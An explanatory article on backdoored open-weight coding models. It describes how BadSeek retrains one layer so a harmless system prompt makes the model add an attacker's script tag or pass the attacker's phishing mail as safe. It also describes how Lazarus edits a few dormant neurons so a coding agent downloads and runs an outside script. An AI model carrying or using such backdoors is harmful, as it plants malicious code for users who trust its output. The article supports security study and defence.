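# Demonstrations of covertly backdoored open-weight coding models

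## What it means to backdoor an open-weight coding model

An open-weight coding model is a language model that writes code and whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, usually without access to the training data. A backdoor in such a model is a hidden rule that produces a chosen behaviour, such as inserting a line of malicious code, only when a chosen condition holds. Otherwise, the model works normally. Researchers have built backdoored models to find out how a backdoor gets in and whether a user would notice it. One example is BadSeek, an altered version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct that appeared in February 2025.

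Open release makes a backdoor harder to undo. A company that serves a model only from its own computers can withdraw a bad version, but nobody can reliably withdraw copies that other people already hold. There can be many such copies. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

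### Weights, layers and training

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of open-weight models, defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has about seven billion of them, arranged in successive layers. Text enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer does arithmetic on what it receives and passes the result, called the hidden state, to the next layer. The last hidden state determines which piece of text comes next. The software adds that piece to the text and repeats the process.

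In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the article that introduced BadSeek, Shrivu Shankar (2025) compares the backdoor to a game of telephone, in which each player hears a phrase, adds something and passes it on. A player near the start can change the message for everyone after them, and a person who checks only the original phrase will find nothing wrong.

A language model's input usually contains more than the user's question. The developer of an application usually puts standing instructions before the question, known as the system prompt, which might tell the model to act as a financial assistant and be concise. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The condition that activates a backdoor can therefore be in the system prompt, the user's request, or a file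 that enters the model's input partway through a task.

A hidden rule can enter a model's weights during pretraining, during fine-tuning, or after release. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of material, much of it from the internet. They then fine-tune the model on a far smaller and more selective set, such as good answers to programming requests. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them further or overwrite some of the numbers directly, which is called weight editing.

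### Trigger, payload and the two rates

A backdoor's trigger is the input or context that activates it, and its payload is the output or action that results. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, describes an earlier example from Hubinger and colleagues in which the trigger was a year in the prompt and the payload was vulnerable code where the model would otherwise have written secure code.

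Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this rule as a conditional instruction that the model learns in training and stores in its weights. Nobody can open the model's files and find it as a line of code. The rule is also less exact than a condition a programmer would write, since Microsoft's researchers found that a fragment or corrupted version of the trigger often sets off the payload too.

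A backdoor differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them. Those instructions might work on many models. A backdoor's trigger can be a meaningless word that would have no unusual effect on an unaltered model.

Syros and colleagues put the attacker's aim into two conditions. Let *x* be an ordinary input and *y* the proper output. Write τ(*x*) for the same input with the trigger inserted, π(*y*) for the output with the payload in it, and f(*x*; θ) for what a model with weights θ produces. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the altered ones, the attacker wants

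f(*x*; θ′) ≈ f(*x*; θ₀)  and  f(τ(*x*); θ′) = π(*y*).

In words, the altered model should match the original on ordinary input and deliver the payload on triggered input. Two probabilities measure how well it does so:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(τ(*x*); θ′) = π(*y*) ]

false-trigger rate = Pr[ f(*x*; θ′) = π(*y*) ]

The attack success rate and the false-trigger rate are both calculated from counts of runs. Syros and colleagues gave the model a harmless task in each of five public code repositories and ran every task 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it. One of their payloads gives a remote attacker a connection to the user's computer. In one test of this payload on the larger of their two models, the trigger reached the model's input in 99 of the 100 runs that contained it. Across the five repositories, the payload then worked in 19 of 19, 20 of 20, 20 of 20, 19 of 20 and 10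 of 20 runs. The average of those five percentages gives an attack success rate of 89.0%. The payload also appeared in five of the 100 runs without the trigger, all in the same repository, so the false-trigger rate was 5.0%.

The 5% false-trigger rate would probably ruin the attack. Suppose the trigger appears in one working session out of a thousand. Over a thousand sessions, the payload would appear about once because of the trigger and about fifty times without it, and somebody would start to investigate. The other eleven combinations of model, payload and training mix in the same experiment each had no false triggers in 100 runs, though that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

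The definition of a successful attack depends on the type of model. For a model that only writes code, success means that the malicious code appears in the answer. A coding agent is a model that plans steps, edits files and runs commands, with a surrounding program, the harness, that executes the actions it requests. For an agent, Syros and colleagues count a success only if the command ran and had its intended effect. In one condition, the smaller model produced the payload in 41.3% of triggered runs but succeeded in only 32.7%, because some commands were garbled. They also exclude runs in which the trigger never reached the model, which left as few as 11 of 20 runs for one repository. A user's risk is therefore the success rate multiplied by the chance of encountering the trigger, and laboratory tests don't measure that chance.

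Clean-task performance, which neither rate measures, is how well the altered model does ordinary work when no trigger is present. It matters to the attacker because few people will keep using a coding model that writes bad code.

### Three dangers of an untrusted model

Shankar distinguishes three ways an untrusted model can harm its user, which he calls infrastructure, inference and embedded risks. Much public discussion conflates them.

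Infrastructure is the server that hosts the model. Whoever runs the server receives everything the user types and can do what they like with it. This was a main worry about the Chinese company DeepSeek's free website and app when its R1 model became popular in early 2025. Users who self-host, meaning they download the weights and run them on a private machine, no longer send that data to the company.

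Shankar uses "inference" to cover the code and file formats that load and run the model. Machine-learning researchers have long shared weights in a Python format called pickle, which can run code when a file is opened, so an attacker can hide ordinary malware in what looks like a model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security firm JFrog of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. That figure is second-hand, comes from a vendor of security products, and doesn't include how many people downloaded the 400. The remedies are well understood, since malware scanners can examine the files and the newer SafeTensors format prevents code from running this way.

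The embedded danger is in the weights themselves, so the other remedies don't work against it. Self-hosting changes where the model runs but not what it outputs. A safe file format ensures that opening the file only loads numbers, but a backdoored model's weights are also valid numbers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, notes that the SafeTensors format mitigates attacks through loading but does not address malicious behaviour by the model. NIST likewise accepts that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but holds that poisoned models call for new methods. A malware scanner looks for hostile instructions in the file, and a backdoored model's file may contain none. The model writes the hostile code later, and that code does its damage when a person or a harness runs it.

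A backdoor can bring back the data exposure that self-hosting was meant to prevent. In experiments by Syros and colleagues, one payload installs a hook that sends every command the user runs to an outside address, even though the model runs entirely on the user's own machine.

One attack does not fit neatly into Shankar's scheme. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model. GGUF, a common format for local use, stores the template in the same file as the weights. The attack belongs with the loading danger because it tampers with what surrounds the weights, but it produces a trigger and a payload, as in a backdoored model. A user who has made sure that the weights are genuine and the weight format is safe would still have to check the template.

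### Who could put the backdoor in

The original publisher has the most power to backdoor a model because it chooses the data and the training method, and produces the files that everyone else treats as the reference. If it puts in a backdoor, the public has no clean original. Shankar raises this against the common suggestion that users compare a suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from, which assumes that a version without the backdoor was ever uploaded. The fear that a government might have interfered with DeepSeek R1 concerns the publisher, and Shankar leaves open whether that model contains a backdoor. BadSeek demonstrates a different case, in which Shankar altered a model that another organisation had released.

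That makes the attacker a third party who modifies a model and uploads it again. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across jurisdictions, which makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. Syros and colleagues also study this kind of attacker. Their attacker selects the training examples, the trigger and the payload, publishes the result as a checkpoint (one saved set of weights) with an attractive claim about its abilities, and then loses control of it. The attacker cannot choose who downloads the model or which harness they use, so the backdoor has to lie dormant and work in environments the attacker never sees.

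When someone re-uploads a modified model, a user can compare its weights with those of the clean original. But the uploader openly admits to having changed the model. As Shankar notes, the uploader can attribute the differences to a small improvement or to rounding that makes the model more compact, and the weights alone will not show whether that is true. The chat-template attacker is a re-uploader with fewer resources, who does not need to train the model and only has to publish a file that others will download.

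An outsider can plant training data without directly altering the model. NIST treats control over training data and control over the model as separate capabilities. In its example, an outsider might gain control over training data when a dataset is a list of web addresses, by buying domains on the list and replacing the sites' content. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who poses as a data supplier and sells or gives a developer recordings of agents at work, some of them poisoned. It treats the release of a backdoored base model as a separate threat. Someone who releases a model can test the backdoor first, while a data supplier can't be sure that the developer's training will produce one that works.

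It is debatable how realistic the outsider is. NIST calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, but also says that attacks on generative models may be practical because they can need only a relatively small part of the data. The real cases it lists are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. All three kept learning from public input after their release, which a downloaded checkpoint does not do, so they are weak evidence for or against the threat to coding models.

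### Authentic weights and trustworthy weights

A careful user may check a downloaded model against a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents. If someone alters the file, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match. A digital signature also identifies the signer, because only the holder of a secret key or a verified account can produce it. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check that nobody has added, removed or modified any files in one of the company's models, and then that a particular IBM address signed them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* similarly describes the purpose of signing as confirming that the model is exactly what its creators intended.

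A signature check detects files that someone has altered and passed off as the original publisher's. It would also detect a swapped chat template, provided the publisher had signed the original template. It does not detect a backdoor that was present when the files were signed. A publisher can sign a model it backdoored itself, or unknowingly sign one that an outsider backdoored by poisoning the training data. Someone who re-uploads a backdoored model under a new name can also sign it, and the signature will correctly identify the re-uploader.

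A signature can establish that weights are authentic, meaning that the named publisher released them. Whether they are also trustworthy, meaning free of a hidden rule, depends on how someone made them. Google (2025), which promotes model signing, says users can trust a signed model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Users cannot test that assumption from the downloaded files.

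The security company HiddenLayer recalls an example from conventional software, the attack on the software maker SolarWinds. In that attack, backdoored program libraries went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid digital signature.

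## How BadSeek was built and what it did

Shrivu Shankar built BadSeek while working at Abnormal AI, an email security company. Abnormal AI's staff profile, *Shrivu Shankar*, describes his job as training deep-learning models to combat cyberattacks. By August 2025 he was vice-president for AI strategy, according to the company's *Meet Shrivu Shankar, VP of AI Strategy* (2025). He published BadSeek on his own blog, though, and used his own web domain as the attacker's in the demonstrations.

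Shankar created the repository for BadSeek's code on 30 January 2025, according to RepositoryStats' *sshh12 / llm_backdoor* (2025). On 20 February he announced the model under the username sshh12 in *Show HN* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He told one reader that he had seen a lot of people reason that "if I can run it locally, nothing can go wrong", and BadSeek was his counterexample.

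The name BadSeek is a pun on DeepSeek and, as another reader of the thread complained, slightly misleading, because the model contains nothing from DeepSeek. Shankar started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released under a permissive licence. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as one of six sizes of the same coding model, all trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

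### Swapping one system prompt for another

A developer might write in the system prompt that the model is an expert in building web pages. Shankar wanted the model to behave as though the developer had also asked for a reference to Shankar's domain in every page. He altered the first of the model's 28 layers, rather than taking the obvious approach of fine-tuning the model on many examples of such pages. The altered layer turns the harmless prompt into the hidden state that a prompt that included the instruction about the domain would have produced. The other 27 layers are unchanged from Alibaba's release. They work from the first layer's output, so they handle the request as if the developer had written the other prompt.

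The training has two steps. Shankar ran the original first layer on the prompts he wanted the model to act on, and recorded what it would have passed to the second layer. He then trained the first layer to produce the same numbers when it received the harmless prompts. As a formula, he was looking for the weights φ′ given by

φ′ = arg min over φ of the average, across all (*s*, *t*) and *u*, of *d*( F(*s*, *u*; φ), F(*t*, *u*; φ₀) )

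Here *s* is the harmless source prompt that a developer will actually supply, *t* is the target prompt, which contains the planted instruction, and *u* is the user's request. F(*s*, *u*; φ) is the hidden state that the first layer passes on when it has weights φ and receives *s* and *u*. Alibaba's original weights for that layer are φ₀. The function *d* measures how far apart two hidden states are, and "arg min" picks the weights that make the average distance smallest. Shankar does not say in his article which distance he used (the average squared difference would be a usual choice) or how he lined up two prompts of different lengths.

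If training brought the distance to zero, the rest of the model would receive identical numbers in both cases and would give identical answers. In the notation used earlier, where θ₀ and θ′ are the weights of the whole model before and after the change,

f(*s*, *u*; θ′) = f(*t*, *u*; θ₀).

If training reduced the distance to zero, the backdoored model with the harmless prompt would behave exactly like the honest model with the malicious prompt. In practice, training only shrinks the distance, so their behavior is similar but not identical.

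The method needs so little because Qwen's model can already add a line to a web page when asked, and the backdoor only supplies the request. This also limits the payload to output that an ordinary written instruction could have got from the original model. An attacker also wants the model to stay unchanged on ordinary input, but the objective contains no term for that. Whether BadSeek stays normal elsewhere depends on how closely each target prompt resembles its source and on how the altered layer treats prompts outside the training set.

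BadSeek is a fine-tuned model, but Shankar trained one layer to match an internal state, whereas fine-tuning normally trains a model to match text.

### What the constraints were for

Shankar set three constraints to make the exploit more believable. One was that the altered model must have the same architecture, token vocabulary and inference code as a clean version. This excludes adapters, which are small extra sets of weights that load alongside a model, and methods that attach learned material to the input. A user who downloads BadSeek therefore finds no additional file and can run it with the same software as Qwen's model.

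Shankar also chose not to train on examples of malicious output, so his data contains no malicious web page or program. Most ways of planting a behaviour require prompts paired with the bad answers the model should learn, which somebody has to write or generate. Training on those answers can also change how the model writes in general, because it learns their style along with the payload. Shankar's data is still incriminating, because every target prompt names his domain. An attacker would have to keep it private, as publishers of open-weight models usually do with their training data.

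The last constraint was to leave most weights unchanged and ideally to modify only parts of the first layer. Shankar therefore ruled out a straightforward use of LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that needs little compute but normally adjusts many layers. He wanted to preserve the model's existing behaviour, reasoning that its code should look the same if nearly all the weights were the original ones.

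The published architecture gives an upper limit on how much he changed. According to Hui and colleagues, the 7B model represents each token by 3,584 numbers at each layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, all of size 128, so it contains two 3,584 × 3,584 matrices and two 3,584 × 512 matrices, or 29.4 million weights. The feed-forward block has an inner width of 18,944, and its three 3,584 × 18,944 matrices contain 203.7 million weights. One layer therefore has about 233 million weights, ignoring a few thousand small terms.

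The whole model has 7.62 billion parameters, so changing one layer of 233 million alters at most about 3.1% of them. Qwen counts 6.53 billion parameters outside the embeddings in the general model whose architecture the coder uses, and dividing that by 28 layers also gives 233 million. If Shankar changed only parts of the layer, the share is smaller.

### The demonstrations and the stated effort

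In Shankar's coding demonstration, the system prompt describes an expert in web pages, and the user asks for a basic page where people enter their bank details. The model writes the page and adds a script tag that points to Shankar's domain. When someone opens the page, the tag makes their browser fetch a program from that domain and run it. The program could read what they type. The domain's owner can also replace the program later, so it may be harmless when someone inspects it.

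The other demonstration uses the model as an email filter, with a system prompt to classify messages as phishing, spam or safe. The model classified mail from Shankar's domain as safe however malicious its content was, and he adds that it did so confidently. The result supports the broader point made by Shankar, who works on email security, that a language model can do damage wherever someone relies on its judgement, even if nobody runs its output.

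Shankar reports that, to his surprise, a reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 system-prompt examples and 30 minutes on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. The launch post shortens this to "<100 examples", which is easy to misread. *Backdoored Model*, the model card on Hugging Face, lists 73 pairs of source and target prompts. Its configuration combines each pair with 200 ordinary user requests from a public dataset, which makes 14,600 inputs. Shankar had to write fewer than 100 examples, but the layer trained on roughly 200 times as many inputs.

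Half an hour is still plausible for that much data, because the training involves only one layer and the model never has to generate an answer, which is the slow part of using a language model. But the figure doesn't include the time Shankar spent designing the method and writing the software. The released weights are named badseek-v2, so there was probably at least one earlier attempt.

### How narrow the trigger was

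Shankar describes the trigger inconsistently. In the launch post, he writes that the backdoor "activates only for specific system prompts", which supposedly makes it hard to detect, and that the model otherwise behaves identically to the original. This suggests a narrow trigger that a tester would be unlikely to hit. He is more careful in the article. When discussing defences, he argues that someone could easily train a model to insert its backdoor only for one particular system prompt, but he doesn't claim that BadSeek works this way.

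The model card shows that the released version had a broad trigger. The 73 source prompts include the default one, which identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. Others describe a helpful programming assistant, a senior software developer, and Cline, a widely used coding agent. Two introduce the model as ChatGPT and as Claude. Most of the rest give it a gatekeeping role, such as a firewall, a loan assessor or a keeper of passwords. A person who downloaded BadSeek to help with programming could easily start with one of these prompts or a similar one.

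Every target prompt on the list also favours Shankar's domain in some way. No pair has the same source and target, so nothing in the listed data trained the layer to leave a system prompt unchanged. The launch post's claim about specific prompts is true in the sense that Shankar trained on a specific list, but it's doubtful that the backdoor stayed within that list. The altered layer learned to add his domain to all 73 of the varied job descriptions it was trained on, and it may well do something similar with a new one. Nobody has published a test of this.

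Whether BadSeek inserted a backdoor depended on the requested task as well as the system prompt, because the planted instructions differed by role. With the default prompt, the instruction was that administrators have email addresses at Shankar's domain. This could affect a program that checks who is an administrator, but it was irrelevant to a sorting function. The instruction for the generic programming assistant was the crudest: put backdoors for the domain into all code. The web-page expert was instructed to include the script tag in every page.

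The email backdoor would be much harder to notice than the coding backdoor, although the coding backdoor attracted most of the attention. If the coding backdoor worked as intended, a web developer using the web-page prompt would get the tag in page after page and would have to overlook the same unfamiliar address every time. The email filter makes an exception only for messages from the attacker's domain, so someone could test it on thousands of ordinary messages and see nothing odd.

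### What happened when other people tried it

Shankar ran a live demonstration online until 8 March 2025, when he took it down because of the cost. Readers of *Show HN* tried it immediately, and two described their results in some detail.

One reader, computator, entered the system prompt and request from Shankar's own article and got a clean web page with no reference to the domain. The system prompt exactly matched the training data, including a spelling mistake ("right" for "write") that also appears in the source prompt on the model card. A copy of *Show HN* made about a year later shows no reply from Shankar under the comment. The reader may have put the text in the wrong box, or the model may fail some of the time, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. One report isn't enough to tell which happened or to estimate a failure rate. If the reader used the page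 properly, though, the backdoor didn't always work on the prompt Shankar chose to demonstrate it.

The other reader, nirui, picked the web-developer setting and asked for a simple login form without styling. The model added the script tag and wrote below the code that it had done so "as per your requirement". The reader had not asked for the tag and found the remark suspicious. A slightly different request also produced the tag.

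One would expect that remark from the method, because the later layers process the request as if the developer had openly asked for a script tag, and assistants often mention requests they have carried out. The planted instruction also contains no request for secrecy. Shankar concedes a related weakness in his article. If a user asks BadSeek for its instructions, it reveals the planted ones, because it has in effect received a false system prompt. A user can therefore check for the backdoor simply by asking for the instructions and comparing the answer with what the developer wrote.

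Shankar says it would be trivial to train out this weakness, so that the model recites the harmless prompt while following the other. He may be right, but he didn't do it, and the change would conflict with the design. The method makes the two prompts indistinguishable to every layer after the first, while a model that recites one prompt and obeys the other has to retain both.

Another reader replied to nirui that plenty of programmers would just click "Apply" without reading the explanation. That is a fair point about how people use these tools, but the code would then go unnoticed because the user was inattentive rather than because the model concealed it.

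### What nobody measured

Shankar's article reports no attack success rate, no false-trigger rate, and no benchmark comparison of BadSeek with the original model. The evidence that the backdoor works consists of the examples in the article and a few reports from people who tried the demonstration. Shankar did not publish repeated runs like those by Syros and colleagues, and the word "reliable" in his article describes his impression.

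The same holds for the claim that BadSeek otherwise behaves identically to the original. The article calls the model "nearly identical" in one place and makes the stronger claim in another. Hui and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Coder models on more than ten benchmarks, and someone could have run both versions on a few of them without much difficulty. Matching scores would have shown that BadSeek still performed as well on clean tasks, at least with the system prompts used in the tests.

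The training data gives a reason to doubt that the match is exact. Shankar describes the altered layer as retaining most of the original instructions, but many of the target prompts are much shorter than their sources and omit details. One source prompt tells the model to guard a password and never reveal it to anyone. Its target replaces that prohibition with permission to share the password with administrators from Shankar's domain. The source prompt for a code reviewer mentions security vulnerabilities, formatting problems and best practices, while its target only tells the model to approve work from the domain and review everything else normally. To the extent that training succeeded, BadSeek follows the shortened prompts, so a developer might notice that it had become a bit careless about details without ever seeing the payload.

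The model card lists six test prompts but gives no scores for them. They would have been a weak test even with scores. Three reuse a system prompt from the training list word for word, and two use a shortened version of another. The sixth pairs a new system prompt with the question about the model's instructions. One of the six tests whether the model refuses when an ordinary user asks for the guarded password, but none tests for stray payloads across a range of ordinary programming work.

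These gaps are forgivable in a blog post meant to show that such a backdoor is possible, but they matter because others repeated its claims with more confidence than the evidence allows. The announcement drew over 400 votes on Hacker News in about a day. The security writer Bruce Schneier linked to the post in a blog entry, *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025), with the comment "Scary research". In *Model Behavior*, an article on the hardware site Hackster, Bild wrote that the backdoor remained undetectable during normal use. He did not report testing this, and nirui's login form is a counterexample. Bild also thought there was "no question" that such models were already in circulation, but he offered no evidence.

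Some Hacker News readers were less enthusiastic. One pointed out that attacks on the training of machine-learning systems had been known for years, and cited a 2010 paper about getting spam past a filter. On this view, BadSeek is new in how it applies the idea to a language model, which seems about right.

Shankar also claims in the article that it would be nearly as easy to build a BadSeek version of a reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1, which writes out its working before it answers. The altered model would reason innocently and then produce malicious output, so its working would not reveal the planted instruction. He did not build one. BadSeek mentioned its planted instruction in an answer without being asked, so a reasoning model altered in the same way would quite likely mention it in its working too, unless the attacker added further training to prevent that.

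## Backdoors made by editing a few neurons

BadSeek took half an hour of training and changed at most about 3% of its model's weights. A much smaller change can be enough, and an attacker can calculate most of it directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that plants a hidden command in a coding agent by altering fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a feed-forward block. The researchers work at Microsoft, which publicised the method in November 2026.

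Like Shankar, the security firm Synacktiv warns that broad fine-tuning could disturb a model's general behaviour, and it adds that such training is expensive.

### Earlier edits

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin backdoored trained image classifiers by changing their weights by hand, without the original training data. To find spare neurons, they switched off each neuron in turn and checked whether the classifier got worse at labelling about 100 images. They then strengthened the connections of some spare neurons, so that a small pattern in an image would activate them and push the classifier towards a label of the attacker's choice. Across four datasets and four network designs, at least 96% of triggered images got that label, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 3%.

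This payload is only one label per image because the model is a classifier, whereas a language model has to write a command token by token and get every token right.

In 2023, the company Mithril Security changed a fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model, and called the result PoisonGPT. It used a technique that other researchers had developed for updating what a model knows, which adds a small correction to a matrix of weights, W. For an input *h*, the corrected matrix gives

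(W + *b c*ᵀ) *h* = W*h* + (*c* · *h*) *b*

Here *c* · *h* is a number that measures how strongly the input matches a chosen pattern *c*. On most inputs it is close to zero and the output hardly changes. When the input concerns the chosen fact, the number is large and the matrix adds the vector *b*, which causes the later layers to produce the false answer. Mithril Security uploaded the model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

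BadEdit, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, adapted this kind of editing to plant backdoors. Zeng and colleagues point out that such edits control the wording less exactly as the target text gets longer. This is a bigger problem for planting commands than for planting false statements, because one wrong character will usually make a command fail.

### A feed-forward block as a sum

Lazarus gets exact control by working on individual neurons in the last feed-forward block. Each neuron has three lists of weights, *g*, *u* and *d*, which are as long as the hidden state *h* that enters the block. The block's output is a sum with one term for each of its N neurons:

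FF(*h*) = *a*₁(*h*) *d*₁ + *a*₂(*h*) *d*₂ + … + *a*_N(*h*) *d*_N

where *a*ₙ(*h*) = silu(*g*ₙ · *h*) × (*u*ₙ · *h*)  and  silu(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function silu works as a soft switch. For *z* = 5 it gives about 4.97, and for *z* = −10 it gives about −0.0005. The list *g* therefore determines when a neuron contributes to the sum, and *d* determines what it adds.

After the last block, the model compares the hidden state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The more closely the hidden state points in the direction of a token's vector, the higher that token's score. If a neuron in the last block has a *d* that points along a token's vector, it raises that token's score directly, and no later layer can change the result.

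### Why a silent neuron is safe to change

Suppose an attacker replaces the weights of neuron *k*. Writing *a*′ and *d*′ for the new values, the block's output changes by

*a*′ₖ(*h*) *d*′ₖ − *a*ₖ(*h*) *d*ₖ

If both terms are close to zero on ordinary input, the model behaves as before. The attacker makes the old term small by picking a neuron that contributed almost nothing. The new term is small if the new *g* keeps the switch off until the trigger appears.

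Zeng and colleagues call such neurons dormant. They identify them by forcing a group of neurons to zero and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Their measure is KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as the distributions differ. The average divergence stayed below 0.001 when they silenced 128 neurons at once in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work, and in Qwen3.6-27B. A standard inequality implies that the probability moved from some tokens to others is then at most √(0.001/2), or about 2.2 percentage points, on average. Nemotron has more than 12,000 neurons in its last block, so the attacker has many to choose from.

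The researchers also prove that if silencing the chosen neurons causes an average divergence of at most κ, the attacker can find new weights that create the backdoor and shift ordinary predictions by no more than √(κ/2) + ε on average, with ε as small as the attacker likes. The proof covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker measured, and it assumes that the new neurons can cleanly separate triggered text from everything else.

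Tests with simple linear classifiers support that assumption but don't prove it. The classifiers used the hidden state just before the last block to distinguish triggered from trigger-free text, with over 96% accuracy on all three models in the study. But they also did better than chance when the text stopped before the trigger, so the surrounding text also differed between the two groups. A backdoor fitted to the same data might therefore respond partly to the kind of task.

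### One neuron for each token

Each neuron has only one *d*, so it pushes towards the same token whenever it fires. As Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, "One reprogrammed neuron can inject one token." For a payload of seven tokens, Lazarus uses seven neurons and sets each one to respond to the trigger followed by the part of the payload already written. The trigger activates the neuron for the first token. Writing that token changes the hidden state, which activates the next neuron, and so on to the end of the payload.

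The proof shows that one neuron per token is enough, given the conditions above and a few others. It doesn't show in general that an attacker needs that many, because several positions in a payload might be able to share neurons. The researchers rule out sharing only by adding a strong assumption.

The main tests used a harmless command that prints a marker. Inserting this command required editing seven neurons in Nemotron and six in Qwen, presumably because the two models divide the same text into tokens differently. The limit on length hardly restricts a real attacker, because a short command can download and run a program of any size. In a demonstration described by TechRadar, Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in Nemotron and asked the agent to fix a server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then a "connection refused" error appeared, and the model issued a terminal command to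 download and run an outside script.

### Results by model

Zeng and colleagues tested triggers in the user's request and triggers that appear later, such as in a command's output. The results below are for triggers that appear later. In these results, an "example" is either a recorded agent run or an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate |
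|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

The attack used more data than the 23 examples, seven with the trigger and 16 without. Zeng and colleagues had already chosen the seven Nemotron neurons using about 1,600 trigger-free examples, and they used a separate validation set to pick the best version of each edit. An attacker could collect similar data by running the model on ordinary tasks, so this adds only modest extra work. The additional training examples mainly reduced the disturbance to ordinary predictions on Nemotron, by a factor of about eight, and mainly raised the success rate on Qwen.

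Qwen's success rate may be lower partly because its test was harder. The Nemotron experiment used the same harness for training and testing, while the Qwen experiment trained on recordings from two harnesses and added a third for the test. With the full training set, Qwen's edit scored 98.2% on validation data that resembled its training data, but 83.7% on the final test. On the third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, the chosen edits scored 98.7% and 100% for the two kinds of trigger, but those are also validation scores.

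To measure the rates in the table, the researchers gave the edited model the text of a recorded run, supplied the correct payload tokens one at a time, and checked whether the model would have predicted each one. They also trained on the full set and then let the edited Nemotron write freely for up to two responses per run. The payload appeared in 98.9% of runs with the trigger in the request and 98.7% of runs with the later kind of trigger. However, the edit for the later kind also produced the payload in three of 2,169 trigger-free runs (0.14%). At the trigger frequency assumed earlier, one session in a thousand, that rate would produce slightly more payloads in sessions without the trigger than in sessions with it.

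All the success rates in the table are for a version of Lazarus that used some gradient training, despite the claim that it works "without model training". An attacker can instead calculate all the new weights directly, and the researchers tested that version too. On Nemotron with the later kind of trigger, its average divergence on ordinary input was 2.8, because the new neurons did not switch off completely and their large output weights magnified the remaining activation. A few hundred steps of gradient training, restricted to the chosen neurons, reduced the divergence to 0.002.

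Zeng and colleagues measured clean-task performance, which Shankar did not do for BadSeek. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 and two edited versions solved 37 each. With one attempt per task, that difference could easily be chance. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original averaged 61.7% and the edited versions 57.5% and 60.4%. The edited versions' averages on the 2026 competition were almost unchanged from the original's. A larger test might find a small real loss, though few users would notice it.

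### An unfamiliar harness

An agent's harness runs a command only if the model writes it in the expected format. One harness might require a JSON object, while another requires a marked block of shell code. The same command therefore needs different tokens in different harnesses, and the attacker doesn't choose the harness.

To test this, the researchers made a larger, 60-neuron edit to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on 15 action formats. It produced the complete action in 26% of triggered runs on one familiar harness, 75% on another, and 40% (22 of 55) on a third whose format was not in the training data. The true rate for the third harness could plausibly be from about 28% to 53%. These were again predictions on recorded runs.

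The transfer shows that the edit did more than memorise one string, since the model fitted the command into a format the edit had not been trained on. But the failures suggest that the backdoor would be unreliable in real use. On the harness with the 26% rate, 96 runs failed. In 88 of them, the model predicted every token of the command correctly but made a mistake in the surrounding syntax. A format's punctuation can evidently affect the success rate more than whether the format is new. The researchers think more examples per format might help, as they had only 36 or 37 triggered examples for each.

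A 40% success rate is poor for an attacker with one particular target, and a failed attempt could leave a malformed malicious command in the logs. An attacker who expects thousands of downloads might accept that rate, although more people could then find the failures.

### How Claude found the idea

The paper credits its core idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The idea is to change dormant neurons one by one and chain them into a payload. According to TechRadar, Papailiopoulos had asked Claude Code to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Claude Code then identified the dormant neurons and refined the attack over several experiments. Microsoft's blog post, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, says Claude Code "discovered most of this threat autonomously".

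Parts of the idea had already been published. Hong and colleagues had reused spare neurons in image classifiers, and a 2018 defence removed neurons that stayed dormant on clean data because a backdoor might be using them. The one-neuron-per-token chain appears to be new. It is unclear from the paper how much guidance Claude Code received, and the person asking it was a principal researcher at Microsoft who could recognise a promising result. The researchers then spent months working out the theory and testing the method on other models.

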